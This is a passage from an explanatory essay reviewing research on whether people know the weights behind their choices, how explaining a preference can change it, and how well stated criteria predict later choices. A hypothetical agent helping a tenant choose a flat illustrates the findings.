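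Accuracy also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including reasoning ability, experience of similar choices and how introspective people considered themselves. The agent therefore cannot tell how far to trust Ruth's weights by asking whether she knows herself well.

### What observers could work out

The researchers used 421 observers to repeat the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, but made it much harder for the choosers to outperform the observers. The observers in 1977 had worked from one-line descriptions. Each new observer watched all 100 choices that one person had made in an earlier study, then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. The researchers paid the observers more for accurate answers, but did not pay the choosers for accuracy.

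The choosers were still more accurate than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole decision rule. These results contradict Nisbett and Wilson's expectation that participants and observers would be about equally accurate. However, the observers did fairly well, so choosers could have worked out much of the right answer by looking back over their own choices.

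The choosers' advantage could come from private knowledge rather than introspection. Someone who remembers hating a small flat could infer from that memory that size had mattered, and Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this kind of knowledge. Morris and colleagues think it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and background were no more accurate about the chooser.

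They admit that this evidence is not conclusive and suggest a better test. Researchers could alter how people choose in a way nobody would predict, for instance with subtle visual cues, and see whether people can report the change. For the agent's purposes, though, it makes little difference whether Ruth observes her weights or infers them, as long as she gets them right.

The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, recruited through the Society for Judgment and Decision Making's conference and mailing list, and asked them to forecast the findings. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher figure. Senior faculty had the lowest average forecast, at 0.32. But the group was almost exactly right about decision rules, expecting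 36% of people to identify theirs correctly.

### Why older studies found less insight

Earlier research supported the scientists' pessimism about weights. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies of how well people, mostly clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, could state the weights behind their judgements, and concluded that self-insight was poor. Nisbett and Wilson interpreted the same studies a little more generously, noting that almost all found at least some match between stated and actual weights. They attributed this match to training, since a stockbroker can recite the rules for valuing a share without introspection.

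According to Morris and colleagues, the older studies probably underestimated people's accuracy because the researchers assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In Morris and colleagues' data, only 40% of people did so. Under that assumption, a person who truthfully describes using a shortcut can appear wrong.

Ruth's two flats show how this happens. Flat A scores 9 for light, 4 for commute and 5 for rent, and flat B scores 4, 8 and 6. If she weights the three features equally and adds up the scores, the flats tie. But if she only notes which flat is better on each feature, B wins two to one. An analyst who assumes that she adds up scores will infer from many choices like this that light matters less to her than the other features. When she says that she treated all three equally, the analyst will judge her report inaccurate.

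The number of choices may also affect how accurately people report what drove them. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argue that making a hundred or more choices tires people and pushes them towards simple strategies, such as going by one feature. Such strategies would also be easier to report. Morris and colleagues accept that their design may have favoured insight in this way, but their film study also had 100 choices, and few people in it relied on a single feature.

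Cash and Oppenheimer asked people to make only 14 choices, each among three options with six attributes. People then divided 100% among the attributes to show how much each had counted. The researchers used a different correlation, which measures whether people who report giving an attribute more weight than other people do actually give it more. It averaged about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs.

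These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.80 and 0.86 for homes. They understate what people know, because fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. Even simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights reached a correlation of only 0.59 to 0.65. Another measure separates real from simulated people more clearly. In the four main domains, stated and fitted weights pointed to different options in 14% to 17% of real people's choices, compared with 6% to 7% for simulated people and about two thirds for random choosers. People therefore seem to have substantial but incomplete knowledge of their weights, even after a few choices.

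They also rated their certainty in that knowledge at around 80 out of 100 in every domain, including songs, where the correlation was lowest.

The evidence that knowing one's weights leads to better choices is weak. In the study of songs, 220 people chose one of three songs from a description and then listened to all three. People who had picked their favourite did not know their weights significantly better than those who had not. Among people who picked wrongly, those who knew their weights less accurately gave up more enjoyment, but the correlation was only 0.22, and the researchers had not planned to analyse that group separately.

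By contrast, Farber (2026) concludes that people had limited awareness of how they chose between foods. For *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis at Claremont McKenna College, Farber had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices implied was most important, and about 11% would have done so by guessing.

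Farber's thesis is a single student project with a coarse measure, since it scores people only on whether they named one attribute correctly. Farber also could not identify a systematic strategy in more than half of the participants. For them, the top attribute inferred from 27 choices may be largely noise, in which case failing to name it would be weak evidence of poor self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately takes a large number. Still, people may find it harder to introspect about food than about homes, and the thesis is a reason not to extend the high figures for homes to every kind of choice.

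### Reports that come after the choices

Even the figures for homes come from favourable conditions, because a table that lists nine attributes by name shows people what might be influencing them. At a viewing, Ruth could respond to the smell of the stairwell without thinking of it as a feature of the flat. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has listed them, and that people may weigh attributes differently in real life.

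The timing of the reports matters more for someone in Ruth's position, who has no choices to look back on when the agent first asks what she wants. People gave their weights after making 100 choices, when they had already seen how much the homes varied and settled into some way of choosing between them. Morris and colleagues say their design cannot show whether people know how they will choose in future.

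Nisbett and Wilson suggested also asking people for their weights before they see the cases, to find out how much the later reports add. Neither of the recent studies of weights made that comparison. The nearest evidence comes from Cash and Oppenheimer, who brought people back a day or two later to choose among new homes. The weights people had stated on the first day predicted 81.5% of their new choices, nearly as many as the 83.6% predicted by weights fitted to their earlier choices. Guessing would have predicted a third. But these people had chosen among homes 14 times before they stated any weights, and the new homes varied on the same six attributes.

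## How explaining a preference can change it

Having to explain a preference may change it, even though people who ask for reasons usually only want to learn about the preference. The psychologist Timothy Wilson, who with Nisbett had argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their choices, later studied what happens when people act on the causes they report. He used reasons analysis, an experimental task in which people write down why they like or dislike something before they rate it or choose. If his account is right, an agent who asks Ruth to explain her preference may lead her to choose a different flat.

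### How reasons could change a preference

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, illustrate the idea with a painting by Monet. Someone likes it at first sight without knowing exactly why. Asked for reasons, the viewer finds it easiest to say that some of the colours are not very pleasing and that a haystack is a rather boring subject. The viewer may then adopt, at least for a while, the cooler opinion that these remarks imply. The process has five steps:

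1. A person reacts to something but cannot fully say what produced the reaction.
2. A request for reasons brings to mind features that are easy to put into words and sound like plausible causes.
3. Those features gain weight in the person's evaluation, while features that are harder to describe lose it.
4. The preference changes to fit the new weights, and the person chooses accordingly.
5. Over the following weeks the person stops thinking about the reasons, the old weights return, and the choice becomes disappointing.

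Suppose Ruth has viewed both flats and is leaning towards flat A, the bright one, with weights of 0.6 for light and 0.2 each for commute and rent. On the pavement outside, the agent asks her to explain what she thinks of each flat. She can say exactly how many minutes and how much money flat B would save her, but she struggles to describe how the bright room made her feel. If her weights shift to 0.3 for light, 0.4 for commute and 0.3 for rent, the scores become:

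Flat A: (0.3 × 9) + (0.4 × 4) + (0.3 × 5) = 5.8

Flat B: (0.3 × 4) + (0.4 × 8) + (0.3 × 6) = 6.2

She now prefers flat B and signs the lease. A month later she has stopped comparing train times and gone back to her old weights. By those weights, her flat scores 5.2, and she could have had one that scores 7.2.

The regret in the last step depends on Wilson and colleagues' assumption that people left to themselves often weigh things in a way that suits them, even if they can't explain it. Without that assumption, the account predicts only that preferences will change, not whether the new ones are better.

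Wilson and colleagues accept that people often find reasons that fit what they already feel. They expect a preference to change only when the reasons that come to mind most easily conflict with the first reaction. Explaining why you like a can opener, for example, shouldn't change your preference, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones. Even wrong reasons don't change a preference if they support it. Someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will go on liking it.

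### Jams and college courses

In the best-known test, described in *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with the ratings of trained tasters. Each student tried five jams, picked to cover a range of quality. Before rating them, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The control group wrote about why they had chosen their university major.

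The researchers then correlated each student's ranking of the jams with the experts' ranking. The average correlation was 0.55 for the control group and 0.11 for the students who had given reasons.

In a second study, 243 students read detailed information about nine psychology courses they could take. The experts this time were students who had already taken the courses. *Thinking Too Much*, AcaWiki's online summary of the paper, describes three groups. One only read the information, another also wrote down reasons for wanting or not wanting each course, and the third stopped at every piece of information and rated whether it made them more or less likely to enrol.

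Students in the two groups that had to introspect were less likely than the control group to register for the courses that previous students had rated highly. But giving reasons had a weaker effect than in the jam study. The students who gave reasons rated the courses about the same as the control group did, with no significant difference, and the students who had rated every piece of information differed most from the experts.

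Wilson and Schooler think the two tasks affect people differently. Giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. Rating every detail makes people's judgements more moderate, so they distinguish less between the options, probably because people who look closely at any course find both good and bad points. An agent who made Ruth score every flat on every feature might leave her less sure which one she liked. The long lists of objectives that Keeney and his co-authors recommend might have the same effect, although making such a list involves saying what matters in a decision rather than judging each fact about each option.

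### Posters and later satisfaction

A student who disagrees with experts about jam has not necessarily made a mistake. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and in the poster study they judged choices by how satisfied people were with them several weeks later.

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia were each shown five posters. Two were paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon and two photographs of cats with humorous captions. Twenty-two of the women sat about three metres from the posters and wrote half a page on why they liked or disliked each one. The 21 women in the control group wrote about their studies and career plans.

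The experimenter threw away the written reasons, saying she wouldn't need them, and all the women rated the posters anonymously from 1 to 9. She then told them the study was over and they could take a poster home as a gift. They chose alone from bins of rolled-up copies, so she could not see what they took.

| Poster | Liking, control group | Liking, reasons group | Chosen by control group | Chosen by reasons group |
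|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Altogether, 95% of the control group took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of the reasons group.

The reasons the women wrote suggest why explaining changed their preferences. They gave about twice as many points in favour of the humorous posters as against them (1.95 and 0.92 per poster), but the numbers were closer for the paintings (1.59 and 1.20). Since the control group overwhelmingly preferred the paintings, Wilson and colleagues infer that the paintings' appeal was hard to put into words, while the appeal of a humorous poster, such as one of a cat on a rope, was easy to describe.

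About 25 days later, a different experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone, without knowing which group each had been in. The women said whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. Satisfaction was 0.26 in the control group and −0.26 in the reasons group, on a standardised scale with an average of zero.

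On the day they chose their posters, the reasons group rated the ones they were about to take slightly higher than the control group rated theirs. Their ratings of the five posters were also about as spread out as the control group's, so writing reasons had not left them indifferent. Their disappointment seems to have come later, as the mechanism predicts, and despite people's well-known tendency to like something more once they have chosen it.

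The least satisfied women were those who gave reasons and took a humorous poster, at −0.45, which fits the idea that regret comes from a changed choice. But women who gave reasons and still took a painting averaged −0.10, against 0.23 for women in the control group who took a painting, and this fits the idea less well. Some may have switched from one painting to the other. The numbers are too small to tell, because the phone calls reached only six women in the reasons group who had taken a humorous poster. Wilson and colleagues add that such comparisons are hard to interpret because the women sorted themselves into these groups by their choices.

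The researchers also never measured how much participants liked the posters before the writing task. They inferred the reasons group's first reactions from the control group's ratings, and they inferred that the old weights had returned because satisfaction fell. They say this part of the explanation still needs a more direct test.

### People who know little about the subject

Some people seem much more open to this kind of change than others. In a 1989 study of political attitudes, Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn found that people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after giving reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. For the poster study, Wilson and colleagues divided the women by how many art courses they had taken. The average ratings were as follows:

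| | Control group | Reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer art courses: paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 |
| Fewer art courses: humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 |
| More art courses: paintings | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| More art courses: humorous posters | 4.17 | 4.97 |

Giving reasons reversed the preference for paintings among women with little training in art but changed it little among those with more training. It also lowered later satisfaction, from 0.21 to −0.54 in the less trained group but only from 0.14 to −0.02 in the more trained group.

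Wilson and colleagues explain this by how consistent people's beliefs are. If everything a person believes about a painting favours it, any few of those beliefs will too. Someone with mixed and half-formed beliefs may happen to think of the unfavourable ones. The trained women's reasons did agree with one another more than the untrained women's.

The poster evidence is thin, though. The researchers had data on art courses for only 35 women. The differences between the trained and untrained groups in ratings and satisfaction were not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and training made no detectable difference to which poster people took. The political study makes the pattern more believable than the poster evidence alone would.

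If the pattern holds, Ruth's years of commuting should keep her opinion of long train journeys fairly stable when she explains it. Explaining is more likely to change her opinion of anything new to her, such as a style of building she has never lived in.

### Experienced options and described options

All these participants explained their preferences before choosing, but after they had tasted the jams, looked at the posters or read about the courses. Ruth has no reaction to any particular flat when the agent first asks what she wants. The mechanism starts from such a reaction, so it is unclear what her reasons could displace.

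An experiment with flats suggests that explaining a preference may change it. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?*, Thorsteinson and Withrow (2009) showed 153 students 15 facts about each of four flats, one at a time for four seconds each. One flat had nine good features and three bad ones, another had the reverse, and two were evenly balanced. Some students then spent four minutes listing their reasons for liking and disliking each flat. Others rated the flats immediately, thought about them for four minutes, or worked on an unrelated task.

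Giving reasons did no detectable harm to the students' judgments. All four groups gave the flats similar ratings, with an overall average of 7.0 out of 9 for the best flat and 4.5 for the worst. Listing reasons also didn't lead students to focus more on neutral facts, such as the kind of trees nearby. These made up 16% of what they remembered, compared with 22% for students who rated the flats immediately, though this difference could be due to chance.

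Thorsteinson and Withrow suggest this is because the students had only read about the flats. A visit leaves impressions that affect the choice but are hard to put into words, while a written list of features leaves few such impressions. This would also help explain why giving reasons had a weaker effect on preferences for courses, which students read about, than on preferences for jams and posters, which they tasted and saw. The studies differ in many other ways, but the comparison tentatively suggests that the agent's question is riskier just after a viewing than before one.

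Explaining in advance might still have an effect. At the viewing, Ruth might remember the reasons she gave the agent, and notice train times because she has talked about them. None of these experiments tested this, because no participant gave reasons before seeing the options.

### How much the evidence can bear

Several of these studies are small. In the poster study, only nine women took a humorous poster, eight in the reasons group and one in the control group. The course study had by far the most participants and found the weaker effect of giving reasons.

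No direct replication of the jam, course or poster study seems to be on record. *Studies published in the 1990s*, part of a database of replication attempts run by the open-science organisation FORRT, lists neither paper. FORRT points out that a missing entry means only that nobody has indexed an attempt, so it doesn't count against a finding. More than thirty years later, though, the numbers people usually quote still come from fewer than a hundred participants.

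Ben Newell and David Shanks, whose doubts about unconscious influences came up in the discussion of the stockings, examine the jam study in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from *Open Minded* in The MIT Press Reader. They point out that the students' ratings closely matched their reasons. For example, a student who praised a jam's fruitiness went on to rate it highly. So the students knew the immediate basis of their ratings, even if giving reasons had moved those ratings away from the experts'. Newell and Shanks also suspect that some students tried to keep their ratings consistent with their reasons in case the experimenters were checking.

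The match was just as close in the poster study, where the attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated 0.93 with her ratings. But a wish to look consistent is a less convincing explanation there, because the women had seen their reasons go into a bin, rated the posters anonymously, and chose with nobody watching. It also cannot easily explain their lower satisfaction weeks later.

Wilson's mechanism predicts this close match between reasons and attitudes, since people are supposed to adopt the attitude that their reasons imply. Checking whether the two agree can therefore be misleading, because someone who has just changed their mind to fit their reasons will pass almost perfectly. They will also pass a quick test of prediction. Ratings forecast the choice of poster about equally well in both groups, because the women chose within minutes. But the new attitudes are less stable, which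 makes them worse at predicting behaviour further in the future. In a review of their earlier experiments, Wilson and colleagues had found that attitudes people express after giving reasons predict their later behaviour poorly.

Newell and Shanks also object to the timing of the explanations. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions, so they had to rely on memory, and one taste may have interfered with another. Features that are easy to name, such as chunkiness, may also be easier to remember. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but five students are too few to settle the question. The objection applies less to the poster study, because the women could see the posters as they wrote.

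Thorsteinson and Withrow describe a 1999 study in which Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked people to predict the winners of college basketball games. Those who had to think about their reasons predicted worse than those who went with their gut feeling. The result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the study didn't need to use experts' taste as the standard or rely on small differences in satisfaction. But a prediction is not a preference, so the study shows that thinking about reasons can make people's judgements worse, without showing that it misleads them about what they want.

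This evidence makes it likely that giving reasons sometimes changes what people prefer, at least for a while. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". The evidence is much weaker on how often preferences change this way outside the laboratory, or how large the change usually is.

Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that people can focus on how they feel, without trying to explain it, and keep the same attitude. They therefore do not advise against introspection in general. They also think that giving reasons could help when the first reaction is one a person would rather not have, such as a fear of public speaking or a racial prejudice, because it could weaken that reaction. Giving reasons repeatedly may not undo the effect, however. In another of their studies, people who gave reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about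 as much as people who did so once.

### Unconscious thought is a different claim

Popular accounts often cite the jam study alongside research by the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, who made the bolder claim that people decide complex matters better after a few minutes of distraction. He argued that unconscious thought can handle more information than conscious thought. In his best-known experiment, people read a series of facts about four imaginary cars. Of those who then solved anagrams, 60% chose the car with the most good features, compared with 25% of those who spent the time thinking about the cars, which is no better than picking at random.

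Other researchers have often failed to repeat this result. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, counted 55 published experiments that compared distraction with deliberation. Distraction led to better decisions in 25, deliberation led to better decisions in four, and 26 found no significant difference. They then ran their own experiments under the conditions that seemed most favourable to distraction, and still found no overall advantage for it. Newell and Shanks report a later Dutch experiment with almost 400 participants, in which about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated or not.

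The design also makes conscious thought look worse than it is, because people had to deliberate from memory about dozens of facts they had seen only briefly. When Thorsteinson and Withrow let people take notes, 71% chose the best car, compared with 49% of those who deliberated without notes. Writing things down can therefore help a decision, at least when people are recording facts rather than explaining a feeling.

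These failures undermine the popular lesson that thinking hard about a choice makes it worse, but they do not refute Wilson. He compared people who wrote down reasons with people who did not, and his account does not depend on an unconscious process that keeps weighing the options.

### Asking why and asking how

Wilson's participants mostly judged things they had just come across. People asked about politics often already have a position and arguments for it. Earlier research had found that people who think about why they hold a position tend to become more extreme, probably because they look for reasons to support it.

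In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) thought that a different question would have the opposite effect. People tend to overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks until they try to explain how one works. The researchers expected the same to be true of policies. People can say why they favour a carbon trading scheme by appealing to a value, a general principle or something they have heard, but they need to know how the scheme works to explain, step by step, how it would reduce emissions.

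In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies and then explained in detail how two of them worked. After explaining, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among those who gave their position both before and after explaining, positions also became slightly more moderate. Their average distance from the middle of the scale, which could be at most 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

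The second experiment compared the two questions directly. The researchers analysed answers from 112 people, of whom 47 explained how policies worked and 65 listed reasons for their positions. Only those who explained how the policies worked became more moderate. Those who listed reasons were, on average, as extreme as before, although people whose reason was simply an evaluation of the policy became more extreme.

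In the third experiment, people received a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down or give to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest initial views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained how the policy worked.

Later experiments did not reproduce the moderating effect. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) publicly registered their plans, then repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. People again reported understanding less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. People who justified their existing beliefs came to hold them more strongly, as in the earlier research.

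Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) ran a larger study, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, and found that people were more extreme when they set out their understanding of a policy. FORRT lists both replications of *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* as failures. The original study's samples were small and the changes in position slight, so the later results deserve more weight.

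Asking people how something works therefore seems to make them less confident in their understanding without changing what they want. That could still be useful to the agent. If she asks Ruth how a shorter commute would lead to more evenings with friends, Ruth may realise that she doesn't know where most of her friends will be living, and treat her answer as more provisional.

Giving reasons strengthened positions in the political findings but changed preferences in Wilson's. These results are compatible if the effect depends on which reasons come to mind. A committed voter can easily think of arguments for the position they already hold, so giving reasons entrenches it. A student who has never thought about art posters has no arguments ready and uses whatever is easiest to say. The measures differ too. Fernbach and colleagues recorded only how far a position was from the middle, so a person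 who went from strongly in favour to strongly against would have counted as unchanged.

Giving reasons can leave a person with a firmer opinion than before, or with a new one. In either case the reasons will appear to support the opinion, which is a problem for anyone collecting preferences.

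## What happens to stated criteria once the options are seen

The agent will use Ruth's criteria to decide which flats to show her, however she arrived at them. That works only if the criteria people state in advance predict what they choose later. Studies of jobs and of romantic partners give very different impressions of how well stated criteria predict choices.

### Predicting which job people take

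Marketing researchers often ask customers directly how much each feature of a product matters to them. They call the answers self-explicated weights. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The customer rules out anything unacceptable, such as a flat without heating.
2. The customer rates the remaining levels of each feature, for example journeys of 15, 30 and 60 minutes.
3. The customer says how important each feature is, thinking of the difference between its best and worst levels.
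4. The researcher multiplies each rating by the importance of its feature and adds up the results.

This is the weighted additive model with the customer's own numbers. The researcher supplies the features, so customers can't leave out any they would have forgotten to list.

The main rival method is conjoint analysis, in which people rate or rank complete product descriptions and a statistician estimates the weights from their answers. In *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement*, Srinivasan and Park (1997) found that MBA students' stated weights alone predicted the jobs they took slightly better than a method that combined those weights with conjoint analysis, though the difference was not statistically significant. Conjoint analysis ought to have improved the predictions, since judging whole products is closer to choosing one and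 doesn't require people to know their own weights.

The choice was real and important, which is rare in this research. But the students were unusually well placed to state criteria in advance. They had heard a lot about the jobs offered to people like them, so they could picture the likely range of salaries and cities. An offer letter also states most of these features. Ruth is new to her city and has less information.

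### Ideal partners and actual partners

Research on dating is much less encouraging. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2008) asked 163 students how much they valued physical attractiveness, good earning prospects and a pleasant personality in a partner. The students then went to speed-dating events, where each had four-minute dates with about ten people and rated them all.

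Before the events, men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about earning prospects, as in many earlier surveys. Neither difference showed up in whom they liked. Students who had said looks mattered a great deal were no more influenced by looks than students who had said looks mattered little. Over the following month, the students' stated ideals still did not predict what attracted them.

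Four minutes is too short to learn much about anyone's earning prospects, and students at one university may not differ much in them. Eastwick and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger study, *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, with 10,358 people in 43 countries. People said how desirable they found 35 traits in a partner. They also rated their current partner, or someone they were interested in if they were single, on the same traits and said how positively they felt about that person.

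A simple way to measure a match is to correlate someone's ideals with their partner's traits. This makes almost everybody look well matched, because nearly everyone wants a kind partner and considers their partner kind. The researchers therefore also used a corrected measure, which first subtracts the average answer for each trait. An invented example with three traits shows why this matters:

| | Kindness | Humour | Ambition |
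|---|---|---|---|
| What Nadia wants | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| What people want on average | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| How Nadia rates her partner | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| How people rate their partners on average | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Nadia's partner suits the average person's ideals better than hers, even though what she wants correlates strongly (0.87) with how she rates her partner. She wants less humour and more ambition than most people do, while her partner has more humour and less ambition than most partners. After subtracting the averages, the correlation is −1.

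On the corrected measure, people felt more positively about partners who matched their ideals. The standardised effect was 0.19, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.11 once the researchers accounted for how well the partner matched what people want on average. They also tested each trait separately, for example whether a partner's intelligence mattered more to people who had said they wanted an intelligent partner. These effects averaged only 0.04.

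People who already have a partner may adjust their ideals to fit that partner, which would exaggerate these effects. But the effects were about the same size among people who had stated their ideals before the relationship began.

The study also compared the preferences people stated with those implied by their feelings about real people. Both sexes underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, women more than men. Women overestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, while men underestimated its importance to them.

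### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers counted different things as success. A method for predicting which job a student takes can succeed by using wants that nearly all students share, such as a higher salary. The dating studies mostly test whether a person's ideals reveal anything about that person beyond what is true of everybody. If Ruth tells the agent that she likes cheap, bright flats near her office, the agent may predict her choice fairly well, but could have done so without asking. Her answer is useful to the extent that it distinguishes her from other tenants.

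Whether a date is funny is also more a matter of impression than a job's salary, which is the same whether or not the student likes the job. People who like someone tend to see their traits in a better light, as students did when they watched Nisbett and Wilson's warm teacher. Someone can therefore insist on a sense of humour, fall for a rather solemn person, and sincerely report that the person is funny.

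Flats fall in between. The agent can look up the rent and the train times, so Ruth's criteria for those should predict her choice reasonably well. Her criterion of "natural light" is more open to interpretation, and a criterion such as "feels like home" would hardly help the agent choose.

### Weights taken before or after the choice

Researchers who test whether people choose well by their own standards have to decide when to ask for those standards, and this became a point of dispute in research on unconscious thought. Dijksterhuis had counted the car with the most good features as the best choice for everyone, but a person who cares only about safety may sensibly choose a different one. Newell and colleagues (2009), in *Think, Blink or Sleep on It?*, therefore asked people how much each feature mattered to them and worked out which option was best for each person. By that standard, they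 found little sign that people chose better after being distracted than after thinking.

But they asked for the weights after people had chosen, and critics objected that people could have adjusted their weights to fit their choice. Taking flat A looks like a mistake by the weights Ruth stated before the viewings, but it looks right if she gives her weights afterwards and puts light first. If everyone adjusts their weights like this, good and bad ways of deciding will look equally successful.

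In *The Impact of the Mode of Thought in Complex Decisions*, Usher and colleagues (2011) recorded how much weight people gave each attribute before they chose, and found that distracted people did choose better. They argued that this was because distraction makes people rely more on intuition, not because people keep thinking unconsciously. *Not Merely Experiential*, a later article on the same debate, describes an experiment on this idea. People spent three minutes either drawing their current emotional state, to put them in an intuitive frame of mind, or solving maths problems, to put them in an analytical one.

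One result in favour of distraction doesn't outweigh the many failures to find an advantage for it, but the objection about timing applies well beyond this debate. It affects how to interpret Morris and colleagues' finding that people know their weights well, because participants reported those weights after making a hundred choices.

Asking people to weight their criteria before they see the options also has drawbacks. They have to guess the range of the options, so even sincere weights may be inaccurate. They may also match their choice to their stated weights in order to seem consistent, which would make the weights look more predictive than they are. Researchers can learn more by asking some people before the choice, others after it, and others at both points. Comparing the first two groups shows how far weights move, and comparing the last two shows whether being asked early changes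 the choice.

### Criteria that bend towards a favoured candidate

A change in criteria does not show why they changed. Ruth may have learned from the viewing that light matters to her, or she may have wanted flat A for some other reason and given light more weight to justify choosing it. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found a way to tell these possibilities apart in *Constructed Criteria*, which reports three experiments on hiring.

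In the first, 73 people evaluated an applicant for the job of police chief. The applicant was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise but poorly educated or well educated but not streetwise. People then rated how important each kind of qualification was for the job. They tended to rate whichever qualifications the man had as more important, but did not do the same for the woman. If they had only been learning about police work from the application, the applicant's sex should not have affected these ratings.

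The evaluators agreed about what each applicant was like and did not think the man was better educated or more streetwise than a woman with the same file, but they changed their view of what the job required. This kind of bias is hard to detect from a single decision, because an employer who rejects a streetwise woman for lack of education has given a respectable reason. It shows only when the same employer accepts a streetwise man who is no better educated.

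In the second experiment, 112 people considered applicants for a job as professor of women's studies, and this time they shifted their criteria in favour of women. In the third, 117 people again considered applicants for police chief, but some rated the importance of the criteria before learning whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Those who rated the criteria afterwards favoured the man, but this gap disappeared among those who had rated them beforehand.

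This was strong evidence that shifting criteria caused the bias, because preventing participants from shifting them removed it. But the experiment divided 117 people into at least four groups, by the applicant's sex and by when participants rated the criteria, which leaves about thirty in each.

### What happened when researchers tried again

*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reported a much larger study that combined materials from the first of these experiments and from a 2007 study by the same pair. Uhlmann was on the new team. The original pattern did not reappear. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman for police chief, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference.

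Few researchers expected this result. The team asked 194 of them to forecast it, and 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against the woman.

The applicant's sex also had no overall effect on the criteria, but people who considered themselves especially objective tended to choose criteria that favoured the woman. In the original research, such people had shifted their criteria in favour of the man. This may mean that people still choose criteria to suit the candidate they want to hire, and that this candidate is now more often the woman. However, a result found in only one subgroup is weak evidence for this.

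Tierney and colleagues think that many participants guessed what the study was about. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman, and men may worry more than women about appearing sexist. Attitudes may also have changed in the fifteen years between the studies. Even if either explanation is right, the original finding doesn't support a general claim about how people hire, because the first samples were small and the result could have been due to chance.

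The team did not repeat the experiment on commitment, so its result has not been refuted. But committing to criteria can't remove a gap between men and women if there isn't one.

A 2019 study by Charles Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues reanalysed, provides a better test of commitment on a different subject. Ebersole asked parents and people who intended to have children to judge research on whether young children do better at home or in day care. One method used in the research assigned children to a kind of care at random, and the other compared statistically similar children. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they saw the results from each.

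Participants tended to dismiss a study's method when its results contradicted what they already believed, unless they had chosen a method in advance. Ebersole used a large sample and registered the prediction beforehand, so this result is stronger evidence than the hiring experiment that early commitment can stop people from changing their standards.

It also complicates the idea that such movement is self-serving. An earlier study had reported that people who intend to have children accept whichever method supports what they hope is true. Some of Ebersole's participants believed that home care was better but used day care or expected to, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. They still favoured the method that supported their belief. Tierney and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable, because someone with good grounds for a belief should be somewhat suspicious of a study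 that contradicts it, just as a cook may sensibly doubt a thermometer that gives an odd reading.

### Thirty attempts to reduce bias

Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, gave commitment to criteria a tougher test by comparing it with many other ways of making people judge applicants more fairly. They invited researchers to submit methods and tested 30 entries on more than 20,000 participants over four rounds. Several entries were based on Uhlmann and Cohen's finding.

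Participants decided which of 64 applicants to admit to an imaginary honour society. Each application had a photograph and four pieces of relevant information: two average grades, an interview score and a rating for letters of recommendation. The researchers put all four on the same scale and added them up, and by this total half of the applicants were slightly better than the other half. Participants saw each application for one second, then went through them again and accepted or rejected each one, aiming to accept about half.

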